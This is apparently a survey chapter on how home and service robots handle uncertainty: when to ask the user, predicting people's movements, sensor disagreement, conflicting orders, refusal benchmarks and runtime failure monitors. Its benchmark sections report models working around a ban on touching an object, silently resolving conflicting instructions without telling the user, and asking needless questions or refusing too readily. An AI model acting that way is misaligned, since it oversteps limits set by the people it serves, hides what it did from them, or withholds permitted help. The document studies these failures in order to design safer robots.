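KnowNo takes for granted that the robot can do whatever it decides on. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped that assumption. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts how each would turn out. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. It may also answer "none of the above". Conformal prediction then produces a list, and the robot acts on it as follows:

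- If the list holds a single movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it holds several options, the robot asks what the user meant.
- If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide the arm, and learns from the correction.

One task was to put a cup in a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty". A person had to intervene for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when someone watched constantly and stepped in at will. But Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as a single step however long the answer took, which understates how much help a robot needs if it asks often.

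They also found that the model was overconfident about vague instructions, so conformal prediction produced long lists of options and the robot asked needless questions. Telling the model to reason step by step made this worse, and in some versions the robot asked nearly every time. The robot did better when the model first listed what the user might have meant. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model had to consider both left-handed and right-handed users before judging the possible movements. *CoFineLLM* (2025) addresses the same problem by training the language model to produce shorter lists.

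*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and four other methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, with one vague and one clear instruction in each pair. All five methods performed poorly, and the language models' probabilities seemed to be an unreliable measure of uncertainty. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The size of the calibration set also limits how low an error rate a designer can promise. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) used 40 labelled instructions. By KnowNo's formula, the lowest error rate a designer can guarantee with 40 cases is about 2.4%, which is high for surgery, unless the robot keeps every option and always asks.

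### The price of a question

Ivanova and colleagues argue that a robot should ask about personal preferences but not about common sense. Few people want a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad. The researchers think people will tolerate an obvious question more readily if it concerns safety.

The timing of a robot's questions also matters. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which computer users interrupted mid-task worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious than those interrupted at a natural break. The cup-fetching robot should therefore ask which cup the user wants before it leaves the sofa. People respond differently to questions, though. In the interviews for *EgoAsk* (2026), a system that learns where household objects belong,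 one participant enjoyed chatting while tidying up, another found the many detailed questions "a bit disruptive", and a third wanted to be able to pause them when busy.

A designer can directly compare the downsides of asking and of going ahead. Suppose a question takes ten seconds of the user's attention and fetching the wrong cup wastes two minutes. If the robot is 48% sure of the blue mug, going ahead would waste 62 seconds on average, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected waste is 6 seconds, so it should go ahead. Unlike conformal prediction, this calculation needs calibrated probabilities, but it can account for how bad each mistake would be. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that plans similarly, weighing what it would learn from each action or question against the effort required.

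A robot cannot ask about a mistake it has not detected. Terashima and colleagues gave restaurant customers a tablet with one button that meant "something failed", and used a language model to work out what had failed. The robot completed 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Customers rescued eight orders with the button, so the robot would have completed 35 of the 50 (70%) without it. The button therefore explains only about half of the gain. The two trials had different participants, which may account for some of the rest.

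Average anxiety fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale although few customers pressed the button, perhaps because they were reassured to know that they could. However, some customers missed the robot's mistakes even while watching it closely at a public event, so a user reading on the sofa would miss more. The robot can make a mistake easier to catch by naming its choice, as in "I'll bring the blue mug". One *EgoAsk* participant complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" did not reveal what the system had remembered.

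### When people do not move as predicted

The robot can ask its user about cups, but it cannot stop every visitor to ask where they are going, so it has to predict their movements. Assuming the worst would be safe but useless, because a visitor who may walk at 1.6 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 4.8 metres after three seconds, an area that covers most living rooms.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the predictions widen only when a person behaves unexpectedly. Their model gives each possible movement $u$ from position $x$ the probability

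$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \dfrac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$

Here $Q$ is higher for movements that take the person more directly to their presumed goal. The number $\beta$ is the robot's confidence in the model. When $\beta$ is large, the model predicts that the person will almost certainly take the direct route, and when it is close to zero, every movement is about equally likely. The robot updates its estimate of $\beta$ by Bayes' rule each time the person moves.

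Suppose the robot predicts that a visitor is heading for the door. She can go straight or veer to either side, which would add 0.3 metres to her trip. With $\beta$ at 10, the model predicts a 91% chance that she goes straight and a 4.5% chance that she veers to each side. With $\beta$ at 0.05, each of the three options gets about a third. The robot starts by giving the two settings equal weight. If the visitor then veers left, the weight on $\beta = 10$ drops from 50% to 12%, because that setting made veering left very unlikely. If she faces the same choice again, the predicted chance that she goes straight is now 41%, down from 62%, so the robot has to leave more room on both sides. Older observations gradually count for less, so the robot's confidence can recover.

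Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, whose planner rejected any position with more than a 1% predicted chance of collision. In one set of walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about. The drone that updated $\beta$ generally kept farther from them than drones with $\beta$ fixed at 10 or 0.05, and it arrived sooner. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones were about equally safe. Each recording showed only one person, who could not react to the drone.

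Navigating around several people at once is harder than navigating around one. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a test of a similar method on a real robot, which at first was too cautious around groups. After the researchers changed how it modelled people's possible movements, the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second.

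A robot should also become less cautious once the reason for caution has gone, and Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to test for this. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) reports a trial in which a person circled a robot and then stood still behind it. The area where the robot predicted the person would be was large while the person circled, and shrank to almost nothing about three seconds after the person stopped.

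### When caution leaves no path

In a dense enough crowd, a cautious planner may reject every way forward. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem*. The robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that better predictions of each person's movements do not ensure that a robot can find a way through a crowd. If two visitors walking side by side down the middle of a 2-metre-wide hallway take up 1.2 metres, they leave 0.4 metres on each side, too little for a robot half a metre wide. Even if the robot predicts their present course perfectly, it finds no way through. They would probably move over as it approached, leaving 0.8 metres on one side, but the prediction misses this because it treats their movements as independent of the robot's.

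Trautman's remedy is to predict the movements of the people and the robot together, assuming that everyone makes some room. He tested it over 488 runs in a university dining hall at lunchtime. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because a robot that can't find a normal path may move strangely, as one did when it hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

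*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the robot follow pedestrians who are going its way, which reduced freezing in tests with recorded and simulated crowds. The approach suits a station concourse better than a living room, where there may be nobody to follow.

Counting on cooperation is also risky, because a toddler or someone looking at a phone may not move aside. Fisac and colleagues assume no cooperation. In their model the person expects the robot to avoid her, so the robot alone is responsible for keeping a safe distance. The cup-fetching robot can combine the two approaches by planning a route that needs the visitors to make room, but moving slowly enough to stop if they don't. The separation formula still allows it to move at 0.23 metres per second when it is half a metre away from them, which is fast enough to show that it is trying to pass on the left.

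## Acting when the inputs contradict each other

A robot can handle a noisy distance reading by staying a little farther away. That does not work if one sensor places a visitor within arm's reach and another places her across the room. At least one reading is off by far more than the sensor's usual error, and combining the two can produce a confident estimate that neither supports.

### Two sensors and one visitor

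Suppose the cup-fetching robot's laser scanner places the visitor at 0.8 metres and its camera places her at 2.4 metres. Each sensor's usual error, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.1 metres. The standard way to combine two readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives more weight to the one with the smaller error $\sigma$:

$\hat{x} = \dfrac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}}$

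The two sensors' errors are equal here, so the combined distance is the plain average, 1.6 metres, and the combined error is 0.07 metres. The robot's software places the visitor where neither sensor detected her, and treats that position as more certain than either sensor's reading. The formula for the combined error uses only the sensors' usual errors, so it would still give 0.07 metres if the two readings were ten metres apart.

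The robot needs 1.09 metres of separation to travel at 1.0 metre per second, so it would continue at that speed if it relied on the combined distance of 1.6 metres. If the visitor is really 0.8 metres away, its speed limit is about 0.65 metres per second.

A consistency test catches the problem before the software combines anything. It divides the gap between the readings by the gap that ordinary errors would produce:

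$d = \dfrac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} = \dfrac{1.6}{0.141} \approx 11.3$

A gap of 11 standard deviations practically never happens by chance. The designers still have to choose how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve and the robot compares readings ten times a second, an alarm set at 3 standard deviations would go off by chance about every 37 seconds. An alarm set at 5 would go off by chance about once every two days, but it would miss gaps of up to 0.71 metres.

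The test shows that something is wrong but not which reading to believe, and both could be correct. A scanner mounted at ankle height may have detected a crawling toddler at 0.8 metres while the camera detected her mother at 2.4 metres. Software that assumes there is only one person would merge the two readings into one person standing between the toddler and her mother.

### What a third sensor adds

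Suppose the robot also has a radar, which places the visitor at 2.3 metres. The distance the robot acts on depends on the rule its designers chose.

| Rule | Distance used | Speed allowed, up to 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 1.83 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Average of the two that agree | 2.35 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Nearest reading | 0.80 m | 0.65 m/s |

Voting can make a system much more reliable. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In a simplified example from the paper, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. A single faulty sensor then can't make the car miss a pedestrian or brake needlessly.

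In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small number of misses, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates as $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$. The vote fails when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian, which has the probability

$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011$

That is about one encounter in 91,000. To get the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure.

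The calculation is valid only if the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis. The counts of 0, 1 and 2 do not show whether the pedestrian that the second sensor missed was also one of the two that the third missed. If so, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate.

Sensors often fail from a shared cause. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes how sun glare, fog and airborne dust affect cameras. A car with eight cameras can lose several of them to the same fog. Mixing sensor types helps, but a majority can still be wrong. In the desert races for driverless vehicles that the US military ran in the 2000s, dust from the vehicle ahead could obscure both the camera and the lidar while the radar still detected metal obstacles. In a vote, the two obscured sensors would have overruled the radar. A glass door creates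 the same problem at home, because a camera and a laser scanner both detect the room behind it and would outvote an ultrasonic sensor that gets an echo from the glass.

Neural networks trained on similar images may also share blind spots. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) therefore proposes a vote among several AI perception systems for automated vehicles, backed by a separate path that uses no AI.

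### Why the nearer reading should set the speed

In a post quoted by Electrek (2025), Elon Musk argued against putting lidar and radar in Teslas by asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov says that the sensor types complement each other and are not backups. Removing lidar and radar ends the disagreement, but it also leaves the car with no way to detect a camera error.

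A function that protects people should use the nearer reading, because the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Slowing to 0.65 metres per second for a visitor who is really 2.4 metres away delays the robot by 1.6 seconds over a 3-metre stretch, but if it keeps going when she is 0.8 metres away, it may hit her.

This reasoning is weaker at high speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) distinguishes a *miss*, in which the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as harmless, from a *ghost*, in which it treats a harmless situation as dangerous. A ghost can make a fast car brake hard in front of another car, so the proposed system follows the majority of its sensing subsystems. A home robot has no traffic behind it, but a sudden stop may still spill the water.

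Ghosts also become more frequent as sensors are added. If each of three sensors gives a false near reading 1% of the time, a robot that always uses the nearest reading will slow down needlessly about 3% of the time. Designers can limit the effect of ghosts by using the nearest reading only for the speed limit and the vote for the task, such as working out where to hand over the cup.

A cautious robot may not need to stop when its inputs contradict each other. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared ways of combining independent systems in a simulated car. One design planned its route using a cautious estimate of the free space and kept driving safely when its main system missed an object or misjudged its position. A simpler design switched to its fallback whenever the safety system predicted a collision, and could not continue.

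A scanner whose reading is stuck at 0.8 metres would keep the robot slow indefinitely, so designers also need a time limit. The robot might turn its base to look from another angle, then switch to a fallback if the sensors still disagree after a few seconds.

### When orders conflict

Averaging works no better when orders conflict. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models plan for robots and found 81 cases in which GPT-5.4 invented a blend of two incompatible requirements. One plan put an object on the "table area of the tray".

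Some conflicts are between people. In an example from *COMMET* (2025), a user tells a household robot to put an apple in the sink while someone else is washing their hands there. Waiting a minute would resolve this conflict. An order can also conflict with a standing rule, what the robot sees, or something a person said earlier. A robot told to lift a box that is too heavy for it should refuse and explain why, since confirming the order would not change what it can lift. If someone asks for a red cup and the kitchen has only a blue one, the robot should say so and offer the blue one.

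When people disagree, the simplest method is to rank them. In *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for language models with several users, each user has an authority level that the model may not change. The model follows the highest-ranked user and carries out lower-ranked users' requests only if they are compatible with that user's. For example, if the top user wants a letter to end with "Yours sincerely", the model drops another user's request for "Best regards" but follows a third user's request for bullet points.

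A robot needs a tie-break rule for when people of equal rank want conflicting things. In a care-robot scenario in *MAP* (2025), the robot serves residents in alphabetical order when their wishes conflict. Everyone can predict the outcome, but Anna always goes before Zoe. Taking turns would be just as predictable and much fairer.

Ordinary software should apply these priorities before a language model sees the requests, because a model may choose between them on other grounds, such as their order. For *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When a single message contained two conflicting lines, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the lines came in separate messages, the range fell to between 23% and 63%. In most conflicts, all the Qwen models they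 tested followed later lines over a policy at the start of the system message, where developers put standing rules. A robot built on such a model might obey one person over another because of when each spoke.

Models also tend to resolve conflicts without telling the user. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that they rarely acknowledged conflicting instructions. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models were good at detecting conflicts when asked to look for them. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) had to carry out the instructions, it asked the user or openly resolved the conflict only 32% of the time when there were one or two conflicts, and 64% of the time when there were five or six. A user who gets a drink and no explanation may never learn that the robot ignored half of the request.

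### A resident, a visitor and a carer

A single ranking does not suit a home, because each person should have the last word on different things. Suppose the resident on the sofa makes her own decisions but has trouble swallowing. She and her carer have agreed that the robot will bring her only thickened drinks. A friend is visiting. The household might divide authority like this:

| Decision | Who has the last word |
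|---|---|
| Limits on speed, force and distance | The manufacturer |
| Stopping the robot | Anyone in the room |
| Whether the robot may touch someone | That person |
| Errands and belongings | The resident |
| Drinks and medicines | The resident, under the plan agreed with her carer |

The resident asks for a glass of water and her book. Nobody disputes the book, so the robot brings it. It declines to bring the water and offers a thickened drink or a call to the carer. It should also explain why, but doing so aloud would reveal the resident's medical condition to the visitor, so a message on the resident's phone may be better.

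She may insist on the water. An adult who can make her own decisions may generally take such a risk, and a robot that holds her to the plan against her will is siding with the carer. But she may have agreed to the plan because she knew she would be tempted. The household should settle this when setting up the robot, for example by letting her suspend the plan after a clear warning, rather than leave the decision to a language model on the day.

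The visitor then says, "Give her some water, she's thirsty." The visitor has no say over the resident's drinks, so this doesn't change what the robot may bring. The robot can still take it as a sign that she may be thirsty and offer the thickened drink again.

As the robot comes back, the visitor shouts "Stop!" The robot should stop even though the resident sent for it, for much the same reason it acts on the nearer distance reading. But if it is carrying the resident's inhaler, a long delay could harm her, so it should say what it is carrying and let her or the carer tell it to continue.

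A resident tells a robot in the morning to leave her walking frame beside the sofa, and then asks it to clear the floor. A later order from the same person normally replaces an earlier one, but she probably still needs the frame. The robot should clear everything else and ask whether to move the frame.

All of this requires the robot to identify who is speaking. If it cannot tell the carer's voice from the visitor's, it should give the speaker only a visitor's authority.

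A robot can also mistake text in its surroundings, such as a note on the fridge, for an order. Software that keeps commands from recognised people separate from everything the camera captures reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### What happens when the order is a bad one

Since 2025, researchers have built several tests of how language-driven robots respond to orders they should not carry out. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of more than 14,000 samples that includes six kinds of defective instruction, such as unsafe or physically impossible ones. It also introduced a model for robot arms that can reject such instructions.

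Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks focus on physical danger. The first, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tested "constitutions", rules of safe behaviour written in plain language and placed at the start of a model's prompt. Automatically amending one constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned injury reports from American hospitals into 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos for ASIMOV-2.0. They also made 164 images, each paired with a limit on what the robot can do. In one example, each arm can lift 10 kilograms, so heavier objects need both arms and anything over 20 kilograms is too heavy. The user then asks the model to point to the objects the robot can handle.

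The best models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario an average of 92.3% of the time. They did worse when they had to judge an action or watch a video. The models tested broke the rules for 38.6% to 75% of the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres.

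In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

Yeke and colleagues tested whether models decline orders that are harmless but impossible or unclear. They paired 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions, 837 of them contradictory, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it". The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so in only 16.5%. GPT-5.4 was less likely to decline when allowed more reasoning, perhaps because it found more workarounds. In 137 cases it tried to get round a ban on touching something, for example by pushing a cup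 with a cloth.

When the prompt said that declining was acceptable and listed when to do it, the rate at which Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on a sample of 1,000 tasks. However, the benchmark contained only instructions that a robot should decline, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark also counts a plan to search for a missing object as a failure, although searching is often what a mobile robot should do. *VLN-NF* (2026) found that merely adding a "not found" option could make robots that search for objects in a building give up too early.

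### Failing is not the same as refusing

These tests judge models' verbal responses, but a vision-language-action model usually produces only movement. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight such models 2,826 simulated tasks with a false or contradictory premise and compared each attempt with the same model's attempt at a valid version of the task.

The models completed 79% to 99% of the valid tasks. With the invalid instructions, they still completed the original task 23% to 77% of the time. One model, π0.5, did so 93.8% of the time when the instruction contradicted itself, compared with 95.0% for the valid versions. The researchers used versions adapted to this set of simulated tasks, so some may have been repeating familiar movements that depended little on the instructions.

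Even when a model did not complete the original task, it often moved towards the same object along a similar path and failed later. Hou and colleagues call this *failed persistence*. An evaluator who looked only at the result might mistake it for a refusal, but the arm would still move past someone standing beside the robot. Telling the models to check the premise first did not reliably help. For OpenVLA, it reduced completion of the original task under invalid instructions by 5 percentage points, but also reduced success on valid tasks by 20 points.

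### Checking each action before it happens

The newest general-purpose models can control a robot arm directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Some orders were unsafe from the start, such as putting a phone in water. Others were safe only if the robot took a sensible route, noticed a hand entering a basket, or remembered an earlier remark. The researchers counted both actual harm and potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

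They then added three checks, which they call gates. A separate, faster model uses the camera images to score the safety of the whole task, then of each action, and finally of any release or pouring just before it happens. If the score is too low, the software blocks the step. The planning model and the gates share one written safety policy.

| Model | Harm in simulation | With gates and policy | Harm in 13 physical runs | With gates and policy |
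|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 | 5 |

Without the gates and policy, the models did badly on tasks that needed a safer route. For example, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The models lost track of earlier information less often, but Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of someone who had just mentioned a pear allergy.

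The improvement in simulation is convincing, and for two of the models the gates added less than 2% to the average running time. The physical results are much less certain, because a robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without causing any. Zhu and colleagues also did not test the policy and the gates separately. In simulation, the first gate stopped only about half of the unsafe orders, and the planning model, which had read the policy, refused the rest. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the written policy, which takes almost no effort to add.

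A low harm rate also means little unless the robot does its job. One commercial robot-control service caused no harm in an adapted set of simulated tasks but completed the task safely in only 28% of runs. On the physical robot with gates, the four models that caused no harm each succeeded in 11 of the 13 tasks. All four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. Handing over a cup is less dangerous, but a robot that becomes this hesitant near real people may never finish the errand.

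The robot should not rely on a language model alone to keep it away from people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. Yet Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The cup-fetching robot therefore needs a separate controller that enforces the distance limit using the nearest reading, whatever the language model outputs.

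## Detecting that a task is going wrong

A robot can stay within its speed and distance limits and still fail at its task. If the gripper closes beside the cup instead of around it, the robot can travel to the sofa without the cup while keeping a safe distance from everyone in the room. A separate component, called a *runtime monitor*, has to detect such mistakes. It tracks the robot's behavior during the task and raises an alarm when failure looks likely.

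### Why the robot does not report its own failure

A vision-language-action model can produce its next movement without checking whether the last one worked. The model has usually learned from demonstrations in which people completed the task, so it has few examples of missed grasps or how to recover from them. *SAFE* (2025) describes simulated runs in which two models missed an object but continued to the placing movement.

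Extra time rarely helps a robot complete a task that is going wrong. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) doubled the time three models had for a set of long simulated tasks, and the success rate rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. They argue that a mistake takes the robot into situations that its training data barely covers, so its next movements are likely to be wrong too.

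As Zollo and Zemel's work suggests, the model's confidence is also a poor warning of failure. Researchers often rate a warning signal by the probability that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal. In *SAFE*'s simulated tests, four measures based on the token probabilities of one model, OpenVLA, scored between 0.44 and 0.54.

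### What a monitor can measure

| Signal | Example | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The cup is lying on its side | New scenes that the robot can cope with |
| Inconsistent actions | The arm plans to reach left, then right, then left | Smooth, steady mistakes |
| Activity inside the network | It resembles the activity in earlier failed runs | Failures unlike any in the monitor's training data |
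| Lack of progress | The robot is still at the counter after 30 seconds | A spill that does not slow the robot down |
| A second model's judgement | The image shows an empty gripper | Anything that happens quickly |

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two small networks to detect unfamiliar scenes. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy the first one's output on data from successful runs. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar scenes, so the gap between the two outputs can serve as a score of how unfamiliar a scene is.

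A robot may work well in an unfamiliar scene, such as a table with a new tablecloth. The monitor, called FIPER, therefore also measures uncertainty by having the robot's model generate many plans for the same moment and calculating how scattered they are. Plans that fall into two tight groups, such as passing a vase on the left or on the right, count as less uncertain than plans spread over the whole table. FIPER raises an alarm only if the scores for unfamiliarity and uncertainty are both high over a short period.

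Generating many plans may take too long when a large model is controlling an arm. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the plans the robot already produces. Many robots plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The paper's monitor scores how much the plans differ where they overlap. It gives a 2-centimetre difference more weight when the gripper is closing slowly on a handle than when the arm is swinging across the table. It also smooths the score over time, since a single change of plan may be justified.

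VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either this disagreement score or a measure of unfamiliar network activity is too high. Seligmann's team tested it on six tasks with real robots, using two models and about 80 runs each. With one of the models, the disagreement score worked better for a task with blocks, while the network activity measure worked better for one with a drawer. On a scale where 1 means catching every failure without a false alarm, the combination's scores ranged from 1.00 for one model's kitchen task to 0.63 for the other model's task with cups.

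The monitor in *SAFE* uses only the activity inside the robot's model. When runs of different tasks failed, this activity tended to move into the same region, called the "failure zone". A small network trained on successful and failed runs turns the activity into a risk score in less than a millisecond per step. On simulated tasks left out of the training, its AUROC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. It also did best on a real Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. But in two of the real failures the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

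Failures are hard to detect partly because a failed run usually starts well. If the robot picks up a carrot correctly but drops it beside the bowl, a monitor trained to treat the whole run as a failure also learns to treat the good grasp as suspicious. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the monitor to rank the most suspicious moment of a failed run above the most suspicious moment of a successful one. The monitor learns roughly when the failure began without anyone marking the moment by hand. *FailureSpot* (2026) also aims to detect when a failure starts.

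A second model can check the robot's work. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to compare images from before and after each step of a task. It judged 77% to 86% of steps correctly on three sets of real-world images, and it can explain what went wrong, which helps the robot replan. However, it cannot warn of a spill while the step is under way. A general-purpose model may be too slow to watch continuously. The one that Park and colleagues tested took 2.3 seconds per judgement, long enough for a visitor to walk 3.7 metres, and was less accurate than their own monitor, which took a thousandth of a second.

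### One monitor from signal to alarm

The *progress probe* of Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, is simple enough to follow all the way through. It starts from the activity $z_t$ inside the robot's model at time $t$, a long list of numbers that the model computes anyway. The researchers run successful demonstrations through the model and label each moment with the share of the task that remains,

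$\zeta_t = 1 - \dfrac{t}{T}$

where $T$ is the length of that demonstration. The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and nobody has to write it by hand. They then fit a weighted sum, $\hat\zeta_t = w^\top z_t + b$, that estimates the remaining share from the activity alone.

While the robot works, the monitor compares this estimate with what the clock would suggest. If successful runs last $\mu_T$ on average, the score is

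$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \dfrac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$

A positive score means the robot is behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The researchers set this threshold from successful runs, using a conformal method like the one for choosing between cups.

Suppose picking up the cup and bringing it to the sofa takes 40 seconds on average, and the threshold is 0.2. After 12 seconds the gripper misses the cup, and the probe's estimate then stays at 0.70.

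| Time | Share left by the clock | Probe's estimate | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | No |
| 16 s | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| 20 s | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | On the threshold |
| 21 s | 0.475 | 0.70 | 0.225 | Yes |

The alarm comes just over 8 seconds after the miss, because the robot must first fall 0.2 × 40 seconds behind. This is soon enough for an empty gripper but far too late for a cup that is tipping over someone's lap. A threshold of 0.1 would halve the delay, but the robot would then raise a false alarm whenever it waited more than 4 seconds for a visitor to pass. Designers could avoid some of these alarms by pausing the timer while the robot is waiting on purpose.

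Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on a model called π0.5. In 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe's AUROC for whole runs was 0.91. With the threshold set to flag 5% of successful runs, it caught 19% of the failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end.

The researchers had the monitor classify each moment of 120 runs on a real Franka arm. It scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans without spilling any, which is worse than guessing. A few spilled beans hardly change the image, and the arm may keep to its schedule while spilling them. When the researchers trained the probe only on other tasks, its score for the beans rose to 0.84. Neither score for the beans is reliable, because each task had only 20 runs.

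The probe's reported overall score on the real arm was 0.78, higher than any other monitor tested. But its simple average across the six tasks was 0.72, slightly below the 0.76 of an older detector of unfamiliar activity. The evidence for the probe is stronger on tasks left out of its training, where it averaged 0.81 and the older detector averaged 0.69.

### Judging a movement before the arm makes it

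Most monitors detect trouble from what has already happened. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also tries to predict the result of a movement before the robot makes it. One network, trained on recorded runs, scores how bad the present scene looks. A second network takes the scene and the planned movement, predicts how the first network would represent the scene afterwards, and scores that too. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

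The prediction adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the robot's model needs, and it helps a little. In one simulated test, the full monitor scored 0.70 on a measure that rewards early and correct alarms, compared with 0.67 for the network that uses only information about the present. The monitor predicts only one short sequence of movements ahead, so it might warn that the arm is about to knock over a glass, but probably not that the robot has set off for the wrong cup.

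### Results in simulation and on real robots

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a monitor detects and the share of successes that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%.

| Monitor | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans (FIPER) | 66% to 73% | 85% folding a rope, 96% pushing a chair |
| Network activity, every moment of a failed run labelled as failure | 64% to 80% | 80% with cubes, 88% in a kitchen |
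| Network activity, start of the failure located | 71% to 89% | 91% with cubes, 97% in a kitchen |
| Present scene and predicted result | 77% to 87% | 71% folding cloth, 90% stacking plates, 80% picking up cubes |

Park and colleagues ran both monitors of network activity on the same tasks, none of which were in the monitors' training data, so those two rows are comparable. The other rows come from different tasks and robots. When Liu and colleagues applied FIPER to their own recordings from a real arm, it scored 80% for picking up cubes but 51% for folding cloth. A published figure is therefore of little use to a buyer until someone has repeated the test on the buyer's own robot and tasks.

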